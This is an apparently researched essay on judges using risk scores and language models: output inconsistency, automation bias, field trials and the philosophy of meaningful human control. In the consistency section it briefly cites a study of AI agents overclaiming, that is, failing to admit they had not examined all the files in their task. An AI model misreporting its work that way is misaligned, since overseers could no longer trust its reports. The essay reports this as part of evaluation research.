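Researchers took 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, so each raised a difficult question. A language model condensed each case to about 665 words, with the facts and the best arguments for each side. The researchers then asked three other models each question twenty times at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always choose the most likely next word. Claude 3.5 gave contradictory answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A fourth model, o1, which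 reasons at length before it answers and does not let users choose temperature 0, gave contradictory answers to 14 out of 50 questions.

Nobody outside the companies can be sure why the answers varied at that setting. One possible cause is that computers round at each step of a calculation, so a long sum can come out slightly differently when the numbers are added in a different order. That order may depend on how the provider divides the work between processors. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then builds on that word.

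A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers conflicted because the model had weighed the arguments differently. This matters more for judges than the percentages do, because a judge could read a draft carefully, find nothing wrong with it, and not know that another run would have produced an equally respectable draft for the other side.

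Companies have since replaced all of these models, and newer measurements mostly concern other tasks. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a language model extracted the legal issues from the same judgments twice, and a tax-law expert compared the results. The model extracted 78 issues in the first run and 83 in the second, of which 63 matched. Within the matching issues, agreement between the cited sources was only 73.2% on a similar measure, though some of the differences were invented citations that a later filter would have removed. If a summary of the prisoner's file varied this much, the psychiatrist's report on page 640 might appear in one version but not in the next.

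Claude Opus 4.8 was more consistent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). It judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had not looked at all the files in its task, to determine whether the agent had admitted this. It judged each case eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of them. This does not show that newer models would be as consistent about law, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately chose legal questions that had divided judges. A judge is also most likely to want advice in hard cases.

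Good overall results can hide this kind of inconsistency. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two chatbots had better answered each of 50 requests, in ten runs at temperature 0. The same chatbot won overall in every run, but the verdict varied on ten of the requests, where any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. A court that checked only a system's overall rate of refusals might find it stable even though its advice in individual prisoners' cases changed from one run to the next.

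Suppose that the system in the release case advises refusal in 70% of runs and release in 30%. Two prisoners with identical files apply on the same morning, and the judge runs the system once for each. If the runs are independent:

- both get advice to refuse with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49;
- both get advice to release with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09;
- they get different advice with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

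With a refusal rate of p, the formula is 2p(1 − p). The factor of 2 accounts for the fact that either prisoner could be the one who isn't refused. The result is highest when p is 50% and falls to about 10% when p is 95%.

Whether this takes control away from the judge depends on what the judge does with the advice. A judge who would sign whichever draft the system produces will, by chance, rule differently on the two prisoners in 42 out of 100 such pairs. The judge can give reasons for both rulings, but chance determined which reasons the judge saw. A judge who reads both files and decides that neither prisoner should be released will treat them alike, whatever the drafts recommend.

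Human judges are inconsistent too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared similar bail cases and found that most judges decided such pairs the same way 60% to 80% of the time. When the two cases went to different judges, the decisions matched only about half the time. The cases were similar, not identical, so some of the differences may have been justified, and the figures are not directly comparable with those for language models. Still, they weaken the claim that a system with varying outputs would make an otherwise consistent court inconsistent. If the system varied less than the judges, it might even help them treat similar cases more equally.

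Equal treatment is only part of the problem. When a language model gives different answers to the same question, the parties and the judge usually see only one of them, and the difference may have no better explanation than rounding in the model's calculations. Two judges can also disagree, but then the parties know that they had different judges, and each judge can explain the deciding reason.

Real prisoners never have identical files, so a court also needs to know whether irrelevant differences change the advice. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability from perturbation stability. A model has sampling stability if it gives similar answers when researchers repeat exactly the same request, and perturbation stability if it does so when they change details that should not matter, such as the order of the documents. A system that has sampling stability but lacks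 perturbation stability might always advise against releasing one prisoner and always advise releasing another, only because the second prisoner's lawyer put the treatment report at the top.

### Failures without warning

A judge who knows when a system is likely to be wrong can concentrate on checking those cases. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake in three of a hundred files. If it flags ten files as doubtful, including those three, the judge can check the ten and rely on the system for the other ninety. If it flags none, the judge has to check all hundred to find the three mistakes.

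People often show, without meaning to, that their work may be unreliable. A clerk who has never seen a certain type of foreign conviction will probably ask about it. A risk predictor might have no category for it and count it as no conviction at all, or as the most serious kind. The resulting score would look like any other, so the judge could not tell which scores deserve suspicion.

The German court presidents call the opposite quality robustness, meaning that a system can respond appropriately to unexpected or new situations without a loss of quality. Robustness is the right thing to ask for, but it is hard to confirm before the system is in use, because testers can only include the unusual cases they have thought of.

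High scores in ordinary tests can mislead a court about how reliable a system is. Suppose a court asks a system 100 questions about old files, once each, and it answers 97 correctly. The court then repeats each question several times in slightly different words, and the system gets only 88 of them right every time. The system could get about one question in eight wrong, but the first test showed only three errors. Such tests should also include scanned pages, handwriting and photographs, which court files often contain.

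A system can also be consistently wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), researchers asked Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 questions about ten contracts, repeating each question for a total of twelve times under four sets of conditions. The model gave the same answer all twelve times to 25 of the questions, but four of those 25 answers were wrong. Those four would have misled a judge who took consistency as a sign of accuracy.

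### Frozen versions, stored inputs and repeated runs

**Freezing the version** prevents the system from changing between cases, so earlier tests remain valid and the judge can still use what they have learned about how it behaves. But the court has to freeze more than the model, because the same model can give different answers on different computing services. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) ran one model on two services with the same instructions and cases. Although the model was set to choose the most likely word every time, the verdicts matched in only 217 of 279 cases. In 28 cases, the model took a side on the first service but called the evidence conflicting on the second, while the reverse happened in only five. A court that rents a model over the internet may therefore get different advice after the supplier moves it to new machines, even if the supplier truthfully reports that the model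 is the same.

Freezing a system forever would be a mistake, because laws, treatment programmes and prisoners all change. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the EU court required the criteria for screening passengers to be reviewed regularly and updated in light of experience. A court could do the same with a release system by keeping each version fixed until people have tested its successor on past files. If the new version would have changed the advice for 80 out of 1,000 prisoners, the judges can look at those 80 cases before they accept it and see which recent refusals might need another look.

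Freezing a language model's version does not guarantee that it will give the same answer twice, as the experiments at temperature 0 show. Some systems also let the user fix the random numbers, which can make the output fully repeatable on a court's own machines. The two identical prisoners would then get the same advice. But somebody has to choose those random numbers, and a different choice might have produced the opposite advice for both, so the advice would still be arbitrary even though the prisoners were treated equally.

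**Storing the inputs** lets other people investigate a decision afterwards, but it does not make any output more predictable. To allow an investigation, the court must keep the file as the system received it, the instructions, the version, the settings and the output that the judge saw. The output matters most. If the court keeps only the prisoner's file, and the same system recommends release on appeal, the appeal court cannot tell whether the judge rejected that recommendation or received a recommendation to refuse release. With a full record, the prisoner's lawyer could rerun the system, show that it recommends release in, say, 30% of runs, and argue that the judge gave too much weight to a recommendation to refuse.

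**Repeating the run** deals with different answers to the same question. If the court takes the majority of several independent runs, the advice becomes more uniform. For a system that advises refusal 70% of the time, the figures are:

| Runs for each prisoner | Chance that the majority advises refusal | Chance that two identical prisoners get different advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 3 | 78% | 34% |
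| 9 | 90% | 18% |
| 21 | 97% | 5% |

Taking the majority result of three runs reduces the variation in advice surprisingly little. Twenty-one runs nearly eliminate it, but they also turn a 70% tendency to advise refusal into near-certain advice to refuse. It would be better to show the judge how the runs split. From a 15 to 6 split, the judge can see that the system produces good arguments for both sides, which one confidently worded draft would not have revealed. The court should fix the number of runs in advance and store all the results. Otherwise, a judge who dislikes the first answer could rerun the system until it gives a preferred one.

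Repeated runs are less useful against failures that come without warning. If an unusual file makes the answers vary, the variation will draw attention to the file. But if the system misreads the file in the same way each time, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did with four of the contract questions, every run will give the same wrong answer. Changing irrelevant details between runs catches some further errors, and so can the explanation methods that show which entries affected a score. The German court presidents mention another approach, in which developers check a program's conclusions against a separate database of established knowledge. That could expose a misquoted statute, but the database would not record that this prisoner's failed drug test was a laboratory error.

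A court could also measure the problem by regularly testing the system on invented files that contain traps, such as a withdrawn drug test, a foreign conviction or a brother with the same name and a worse record. If the system missed four traps out of fifty, the judges would know roughly how often it fails without warning, at least for the kinds of trap someone had thought to include.

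## What judges do when a system advises them

The judge in the release case is free to ignore both the score and the draft. Most research on whether judges use that freedom, and how well, comes from American bail and sentencing hearings, where the advice is a risk score. Researchers know much less about how judges respond to summaries and drafts.

### Automation bias and the pull of a default

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system has not flagged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both from aviation and from monitoring tasks. In the release case, the judge would make the first mistake by accepting the 62% even though the file says that the laboratory withdrew the failed drug test, and the second by never looking for the psychiatrist's report because the summary doesn't mention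 it. The second mistake is harder to catch because nothing in front of the judge looks wrong.

Following advice is not in itself a bias, because a sound score gives the judge useful information. To show automation bias, a researcher needs cases in which the advice was wrong and the judge would have decided better without it.

A judge who does not overrate the system can still accept its default, signing a draft refusal because changing it would be extra work. Publishing the system's error rate might correct automation bias, the tendency to overrate a machine's advice, but it would not reduce the work of rewriting the draft.

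### The first field studies

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores. In one 2019 laboratory experiment it describes, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another from the same year, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's own. Participants in such experiments are mostly members of the public, who have no courtroom experience and face no consequences for being wrong.

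Virginia provided an early test with real judges. As *Judging Risk* recounts, it was the first American state to build a risk score into its sentencing guidelines, so that judges could give alternative sentences to the lowest-risk drug and property offenders. The score was advisory, but Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that it led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. Officials had introduced the score partly to reduce the prison population, but neither the incarceration rate nor public safety detectably improved.

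According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than the advice, while black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than it implied. Some of this may reflect aims that the score ignores. A judge can regard youth as a reason for mercy even if young people reoffend more often, but no such aim justifies the racial pattern. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges always following the advice, and found less incarceration but slightly more reoffending. In an earlier version of the study, from 2019, they reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

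In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked whether judges who override an algorithm know something that it leaves out. They studied bail decisions in an American city from October 2016 onwards. Because the court assigned cases at random, they could compare judges with similar mixes of defendants. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

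To learn what the successful judges did, the researchers collected case-report details that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were much less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will miss court or be arrested again. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges picked out the useful part. The sample contained just 62 judges, so this description of the few successful ones is tentative.

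### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

Unlike these studies, an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether a judge would see the score in each case. At a first hearing after arrest, a judge there chooses between releasing the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and setting cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, estimates the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The researchers gave the judge the assessment in about half of the cases.

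The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions. It also found hints that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) then asked whether the decisions got better, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which appeared in a journal in 2025. They used interim data on 1,891 cases. Their counts show how far the recommendation moved the judge:

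| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

Decisions shifted towards the recommendation in both rows. Even so, when judges knew that the formula called for cash bail, they refused to impose it almost half the time. Overall agreement rose from 70% without the recommendation to 76% with it. Most of that agreement would have existed anyway, so the 76% alone would overstate how much judges deferred to the formula.

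Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so nobody can count how often the judge was too strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating only the difference between the two groups. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people (an invented number). Because people were assigned at random, about the same unknown number, N, in each group would behave well on a signature bond.

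- Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 700 people, of whom 560 behave well and 140 do not. The judge's errors are the 140, plus the N − 560 people who would have behaved well but had to post bail.
- With the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 720 people, of whom 580 behave well and 140 do not. The errors are 140 + (N − 580).

Subtracting one total from the other removes N and leaves 20 fewer errors with the score.

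In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation changed some of the judge's decisions but made no significant difference to their accuracy. They estimated that the formula alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on too many people who would have behaved well. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

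This is good evidence that the assessment did not replace the judge's own decision, but weaker evidence that automation bias was absent. The error rate would also stay the same if the recommendation corrected the judge in some cases and misled the judge in as many others.

### A recommendation without new information

Judges usually receive a score and a recommendation together, so it is difficult to tell whether they respond to the information in the score or to the recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analyses a situation in Kentucky that separates the two.

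Kentucky's bail judges already received a risk level for each defendant before June 2011. That month, a new policy began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Risk was still calculated the same way, so the policy added advice without changing the prediction judges received. The policy made no such recommendation for high-risk defendants, who served as the comparison group.

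Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for the low and moderate groups. Part of that increase arose because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Judges had apparently used the levels in about 80% of cases before the policy. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendation itself, for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

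A second check covered people charged with minor offences who had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, but their chance of avoiding money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright attributes the change in judges' decisions to blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share responsibility with whoever designed it. The results fit this explanation and count against the idea that judges had simply learned something new. They do not rule out that judges treated the recommendation as a default, since accepting it also saves thought. Under either explanation, judges could have changed their decisions without changing their view of the risk.

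In the release case, then, the words "refuse release" might influence the judge even if the 62% did not. Someone also has to choose the score at which those words appear, and that person gains some influence over the decision for every prisoner whose score is close to it.

Fear of blame can make judges harsher too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, though they had not found the algorithm to be more reliable at that time. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct barely changed.

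Judges also follow recommendations that are plainly wrong. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, where people had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. When a mistake made the recommendation too high or too low, the sentences judges gave shifted in the same direction. This is effectively the first form of automation bias, although the errors came from a worksheet.

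### Language models and practising judges

Few experiments have given language models to practising judges. In the main one, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with Pakistan's judiciary on JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). JudgeGPT combines a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with a search engine covering about 129,000 rulings and statutes. Its answers cite the passages it retrieved, which a judge can open.

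The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, into three groups. One group of 1,197 received the tool and six evening classes on using it, including how to check its citations. Another 180 received the tool and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 received only the general course.

Access to the tool alone achieved little. Judges with the specific training submitted about 212 more prompts than the control group, and those with the general course about 25 more. Districts where more judges had the tool and the training also closed more cases. At the median, where about a fifth of judges had both, the gain was roughly 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals did not become more frequent.

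To assess the rulings themselves, the researchers had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for judges with the tool and the training, and 42% for the control group. A language model might be biased towards prose that another language model had polished, but two Pakistani lawyers who did not know which opinion was which agreed with its choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

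The chat logs are better evidence about control. Nearly 60% of the prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help expressing it. In another fifth, the judge handed over part of the judging by asking what the right decision was, requesting the reasoning, or having the tool write an order with little guidance. The training seems to have encouraged judges to decide first and use the tool for narrower tasks, such as improving a text.

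That last fifth is the best available evidence of how often judges who have a language model ask it to do the core of their work. But the logs do not show whether a judge checked the answer, rejected it or pasted it into the ruling. The average participant decided 115 cases a month, which leaves limited time for checking.

The trial has other limitations. The judges had volunteered, and the researchers had built the tool they were evaluating. The court statistics cover whole districts and only one year after the first judges received JudgeGPT, and higher courts may take years to reverse any bad rulings. By the end, 55% of the control group described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, so the trial does not compare judges who use AI with judges who don't.

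A smaller experiment measured what people do when the advice is wrong, which JudgeGPT's evaluators could not measure. The participants were law students, but the task came from the court in Los Angeles. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a company that bought the debt can ask for judgment by default, and the court has to check that the papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this check and tested it in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. For each requirement, the assistant gives a recommendation, a short explanation and the relevant quotations, highlighted in the original documents.

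After 80 minutes of training, 66 students reviewed twelve cases each, some with the assistant and some without. With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took about a quarter less time. Errors in judging whether the papers proved the balance of the debt fell by 62%.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that students working alone had judged correctly, which is automation bias in the strict sense. There were few such cases, and the gains from good advice outweighed the losses. On most requirements the students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, although this difference was not statistically significant. An exception was whether the company had asked for more money than its original complaint allowed, which the assistant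 alone judged correctly 93% of the time and the students using it 91%.

These results concern a checklist whose answers lie somewhere in about 55 pages. A Polish experiment used a task closer to writing a judgment. Language models wrote exam answers, which were graded by judges and experienced members of the country's National Appeal Chamber. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that the committee found serious legal errors and warned that such a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models are old by now, but the warning still matters because a judge with a full list of hearings may not read carefully or look for faults, as examiners do by profession.

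None of these experiments tested whether practising judges would sign a flawed draft in a live case. Planting errors in drafts could provide that evidence.

### Why the findings conflict

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, that judges often override them, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This is a fair reading of the research on scores, and it gives lawyers reason to doubt that a judge who sees a score will simply follow it.

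The review is less informative about newer systems. Most of the scores in use resemble a checklist that adds up points for age and previous offences, and the review identified only one advanced machine-learning tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. More importantly, a judge who receives a score still has to hear the parties, decide and write, whereas a system that drafts the decision does much of that work. Judges may be much less willing to discard a ten-page draft than to reject a score.

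Even the studies of scores found different results. In Wisconsin the advice changed decisions only slightly, in Virginia judges followed it selectively, and in the 2023 bail study most judges made poor decisions when they overrode it.

Judges setting bail and judges passing sentence were pursuing different aims. In a bail decision, the judge must mainly decide whether someone will return to court and stay out of trouble, so a prediction nearly answers the legal question. A sentence must also reflect guilt and deserved punishment, so a Virginia judge could fully believe the score and still have a good reason to depart from it.

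The advice also differed in quality and severity. In Wisconsin, the formula recommended cash bail for many people who would have behaved well, so judges who departed from it were often right. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, departing from the advice usually led to worse results. These findings are compatible because a recommendation combines a prediction with a policy about how much risk to accept. If a county sets the risk threshold too low, the recommendation can be bad even when the prediction is reasonable.

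Judges know things that a score leaves out, such as whether the defendant showed remorse, but they also notice things that don't matter. Whether discretion helps depends on which of these influence their decisions, and in the bail study that varied from judge to judge. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when some judges improve on the advice and others do worse than it.

A judge can control a decision and still get it wrong. Suppose the judge in the release case ignores the 62%, reads the file and refuses release because the prisoner seemed arrogant at the hearing. The judge has kept legal power and influence over the outcome, but may be keeping a harmless person in prison. Poor overrides are a reason to doubt the judge's skill, but they are still the judge's own decisions.

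A judge who follows the advice selectively is often exercising control as he or she should. For example, a judge who accepts the estimate but releases a nineteen-year-old because the law favours rehabilitation has used the score as evidence and decided the case on a ground that he or she can state. The racial pattern in Virginia is different, because a judge who departs from the advice for reasons he or she would not admit, or does not notice, influences the outcome without properly understanding the grounds for it.

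The Kentucky pattern weakens control the most, even where it improves the result. Many of those low-risk defendants probably should have avoided money bail. But if a judge follows a recommendation because it offers protection from criticism, the judge's own assessment of the defendant no longer matters much, and a worse recommendation would have influenced the judge about as much. A high rate of agreement could come from judges like this or from judges who checked each case and agreed.

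### Whether supervision decays

Most of these studies observed people for a few hours or a few years, using tools they did not depend on. Some legal scholars expect, for three reasons, that things will get worse as judges get used to supervising machines.

People assume that a system thinks as they do, so they look for the mistakes a person would make. A judge might assume that a summary that gets the difficult medical evidence right would never include an invented witness. The problem is worst in tasks that people do badly themselves, which are also the ones they most want help with, because they cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

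Supervisors also pay less attention to a system's next output after it has been right two hundred times in a row, and their attention drops sooner the more capable the system appears. The effect seems strongest when people are doing other work at the same time. They may look directly at conflicting information without taking it in.

The third reason is loss of skill. A judge who only corrects drafts gets less practice in finding the weak point of a case or structuring an argument. After some years, the judge may no longer be skilled enough to catch the system's errors, which was the reason for having a judge. New judges might never acquire these skills.

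If this is right, having a judge supervise the system can be worse than having no supervision. A court that planned to let a system decide alone would presumably demand strong proof of its reliability. A court that expects judges to catch the errors may accept a less reliable system, whose errors then go uncaught.

The argument is coherent, but much of the evidence for it comes from cockpits, cars and control rooms, and some from medical diagnosis. No study described here followed judges long enough to detect a loss of skill. A pilot watches a continuous process for a rare fault and may have seconds to react, whereas a judge receives a document, can put it aside until the next day, and hears from two parties, at least one of whom has a reason to point out mistakes. These differences should help the judge.

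They help less in a busy court. Research attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each default judgment against more than a dozen requirements, usually without the person being sued having appeared. Their work is somewhat like monitoring a control panel. The safety report also notes that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a cockpit finding of strong or weak bias cannot be assumed to hold in a courtroom.

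A small piece of contrary evidence comes from Virginia, where judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time. But those judges could see that the scores ignored things they cared about, and working without the scores took little extra effort. A judge has a much stronger reason to keep using a language model that saves ten hours a week.

### What assistance can improve

One argument for giving judges machine assistance is that courts make errors without it. Worledge and colleagues asked trained reviewers to examine 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment by default. In 4%, a major defect, such as a claim that was too old, should have prevented any judgment. In another 10%, the company suing should have received less money. The court had rejected none of the requests in a random sample of 92, although six had defects of the most serious kind.

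Unaided judges also misread risk in predictable ways. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, in Kleinberg and colleagues' New York study, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, treating high-risk defendants leniently when the latest offence was minor and low-risk ones harshly when it was serious. A score could at least prompt a judge to reconsider such a case.

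A system's advice could also help reduce inconsistency between judges. In the Texas bail data behind *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, two of the judges disagreed in 94% of the comparisons involving people aged 24 or under. A defendant of that age had reason to care more about which judge heard the case than about the evidence. If both judges saw how their colleagues had treated similar people, each could keep their own view but would have to consider whether it was justified.

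The same research shows that judges can act on information that a system working from the database would miss. For each judge, the researchers looked for decisions that no good simple model could explain, and checked a sample of them against the hearing records. Every decision in the sample involved an error in the data, a charge from another county that was missing from the database, or a particular circumstance that the judge had mentioned.

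How a tool presents its advice affects whether the judge and the system correct each other's mistakes. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people rely more on its mistakes, while pointers to evidence that people could check reduced over-reliance. In a test with 206 law students that they also describe, highlighting the important parts of a legal complaint cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. For the judge with 900 pages to read, a court might therefore do better to highlight the passages that matter, including page 640, than to provide only a summary.

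### Dividing the work

The scholars who expect supervision to decay propose dividing the work more clearly between judge and machine. Judging consists of many smaller tasks, and some of them need no judge. A machine could transcribe hearings, extract dates from documents, format finished rulings or remove names before publication. Once somebody has established that the system does such a task well, it should do the whole task, and the judge should do all the remaining work. The scholars want courts to avoid having both work on the same task, with the judge nominally supervising. If their contributions to a task cannot be separated, the court should decide openly which of them ought to do it, even if that means banning AI from the task.

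Research outside the courts gives this some support. In 2021, Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms on the same decisions. The assisted people did best in only 16. Pairing people with algorithms does not reliably combine their strengths.

The remedy works well for transcription, where those present can easily recognise and correct mistakes. It also suits the judges in Pakistan who decided first and then asked for better wording. But a strict division would exclude the Los Angeles assistant, whose users worked on the same questions as the machine and improved. The difference may be how little time checking took. A student could confirm a date of last payment in seconds by glancing at a highlighted line, so supervision remained worth doing.

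Summaries are harder to assign to either the judge or the machine. Choosing what to leave out of 900 pages is already part of assessing the evidence, which is the judge's job, but the court would save no time if the judge did all of it. In the release case, the court could split the task. The machine would index every document and mark statements for and against release, and the judge would decide which documents to read in full. The psychiatrist's report would then appear in the index even if the machine rated it unimportant, and a judge who skipped it would do so by choice.

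## Conditions for meaningful human control, and how to check them in a court

Meaningful human control is control that a person actually exercises over a system's effects. Judges have it when they test every ground in a draft, but not when they sign the draft unread, even though they exercise the same legal power in both cases.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the non-governmental organisation Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the attack but hardly controls it. Many scholars and policymakers endorsed the principle without settling what it requires beyond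 taking part, and it still has no universally accepted definition.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe phobia of going outside may see good reason to help a stranger in the street and still stay indoors. A brainwashed woman responds to reasons, but they are somebody else's. The paper applies this theory to people and machines acting together, which in the release case means the judge, the two learning systems and the court's procedures.

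The **tracking** condition requires the whole arrangement to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". To make this precise, they borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people know something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose that the psychiatrist's report on page 640 is a good enough reason to release the prisoner. Tracking then requires two things:

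- With the report in the file, the process leads to release.
- If the report were missing and everything else stayed the same, the process would lead to refusal.

Meaningful human control requires more than decisions that are right most of the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a court that refused to release prisoners from certain districts might be right about many of them without responding to any reason that the law recognises.

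The outcome must also respond to changes in the reasons themselves. If the legislature told judges to give rehabilitation more weight, some refusals should become releases even though the files stayed the same.

The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if two people each satisfy only half of it. For example, the developer of the risk score might know that it works badly for prisoners over 70 but assume that judges will allow for this, while the judges know that they are responsible for their rulings but think the score works equally well for everyone.

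Responsibility can begin before the decision. A pilot has to check the aircraft before take-off, or have others check it, because it may be too late to check once it is in the air. Similarly, a judge needs to find out before the first hearing whether the software allows a judge to do the job properly, and its designers must not make this unduly hard to find out.

A person can understand how language models work in general and still not understand a particular draft. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), which concerns scholars who write with AI, interprets tracing as the question of whether the person directing the work understood the text and endorses it as their own. It recommends that authors log their reasons for individual decisions. A judge might record keeping the paragraph on the assault after reading the prison report, and deleting the one on housing because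 housing had played no part in the decision.

### What the two conditions leave open

Both conditions could be met without a judge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the relevant reasons may be those of designers, programmers or legislators, and that the responsible person may be a designer. Suppose a ministry builds a system that applies the release statute accurately to every file, and one official understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. The system could then be under meaningful human control even though no judge has seen a file.

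This flexibility makes sense for a driverless car, which should obey the traffic rules rather than each passenger's interpretation of them. In a court, it would put someone other than the judge in control. The conditions work for court decisions only if the court adds that the relevant reasons are those the law allows, as the judge assesses them, and that the judge is the person who understands the ruling and answers for it.

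Control can also serve bad ends. In one of their examples, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is fully in control of the unlawful attack. Similarly, a ministry that quietly adjusted a risk score to reduce releases would have a good deal of meaningful human control, and more than the judges who relied on the score.

Philosophers also disagree about which reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to the action, from distal ones, such as general plans and values. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can respond perfectly to the proximal reasons and miss the distal ones. If a judge types "draft a refusal" and receives one that ignores page 640, the system has followed the instruction but frustrated the judge's broader aim of deciding the case correctly. Herman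 Veluwenkamp argues that a system should respond to good reasons, not merely to whatever motivates its user. Without that restriction, a tool that reliably produced refusals for a judge afraid of bad headlines would pass the test.

Even good reasons may not settle a case. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The assault and the progress in treatment might compare in the same way. Tracking would then rule out refusing release because of the prisoner's religion, but it could not determine whether to grant release.

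The philosopher Ruth Chang offers one possible answer: people can create a reason for choosing an option by committing themselves to it. On this view, who decides would matter most in the hardest cases. But Chang is describing how people shape their own lives, while the judge's choice shapes the prisoner's life. Kozlovski leaves the problem open. Even so, if a language model can write a sound refusal and a sound release from the same file, the model may be working properly, and the choice between them is the one the judge most needs to make personally.

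Another gap is how much the responsible person must understand, which the framework deliberately leaves vague so that it can apply to different uses. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system usually behaves, or whether the user needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. In an example by Kevin Baum and colleagues, a recruiter called Herbert rejects an applicant called April because an accredited system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds for believing it is not. He can explain why he followed the recommendation but not why the system rejected April, so he does little more than pass on its recommendation.

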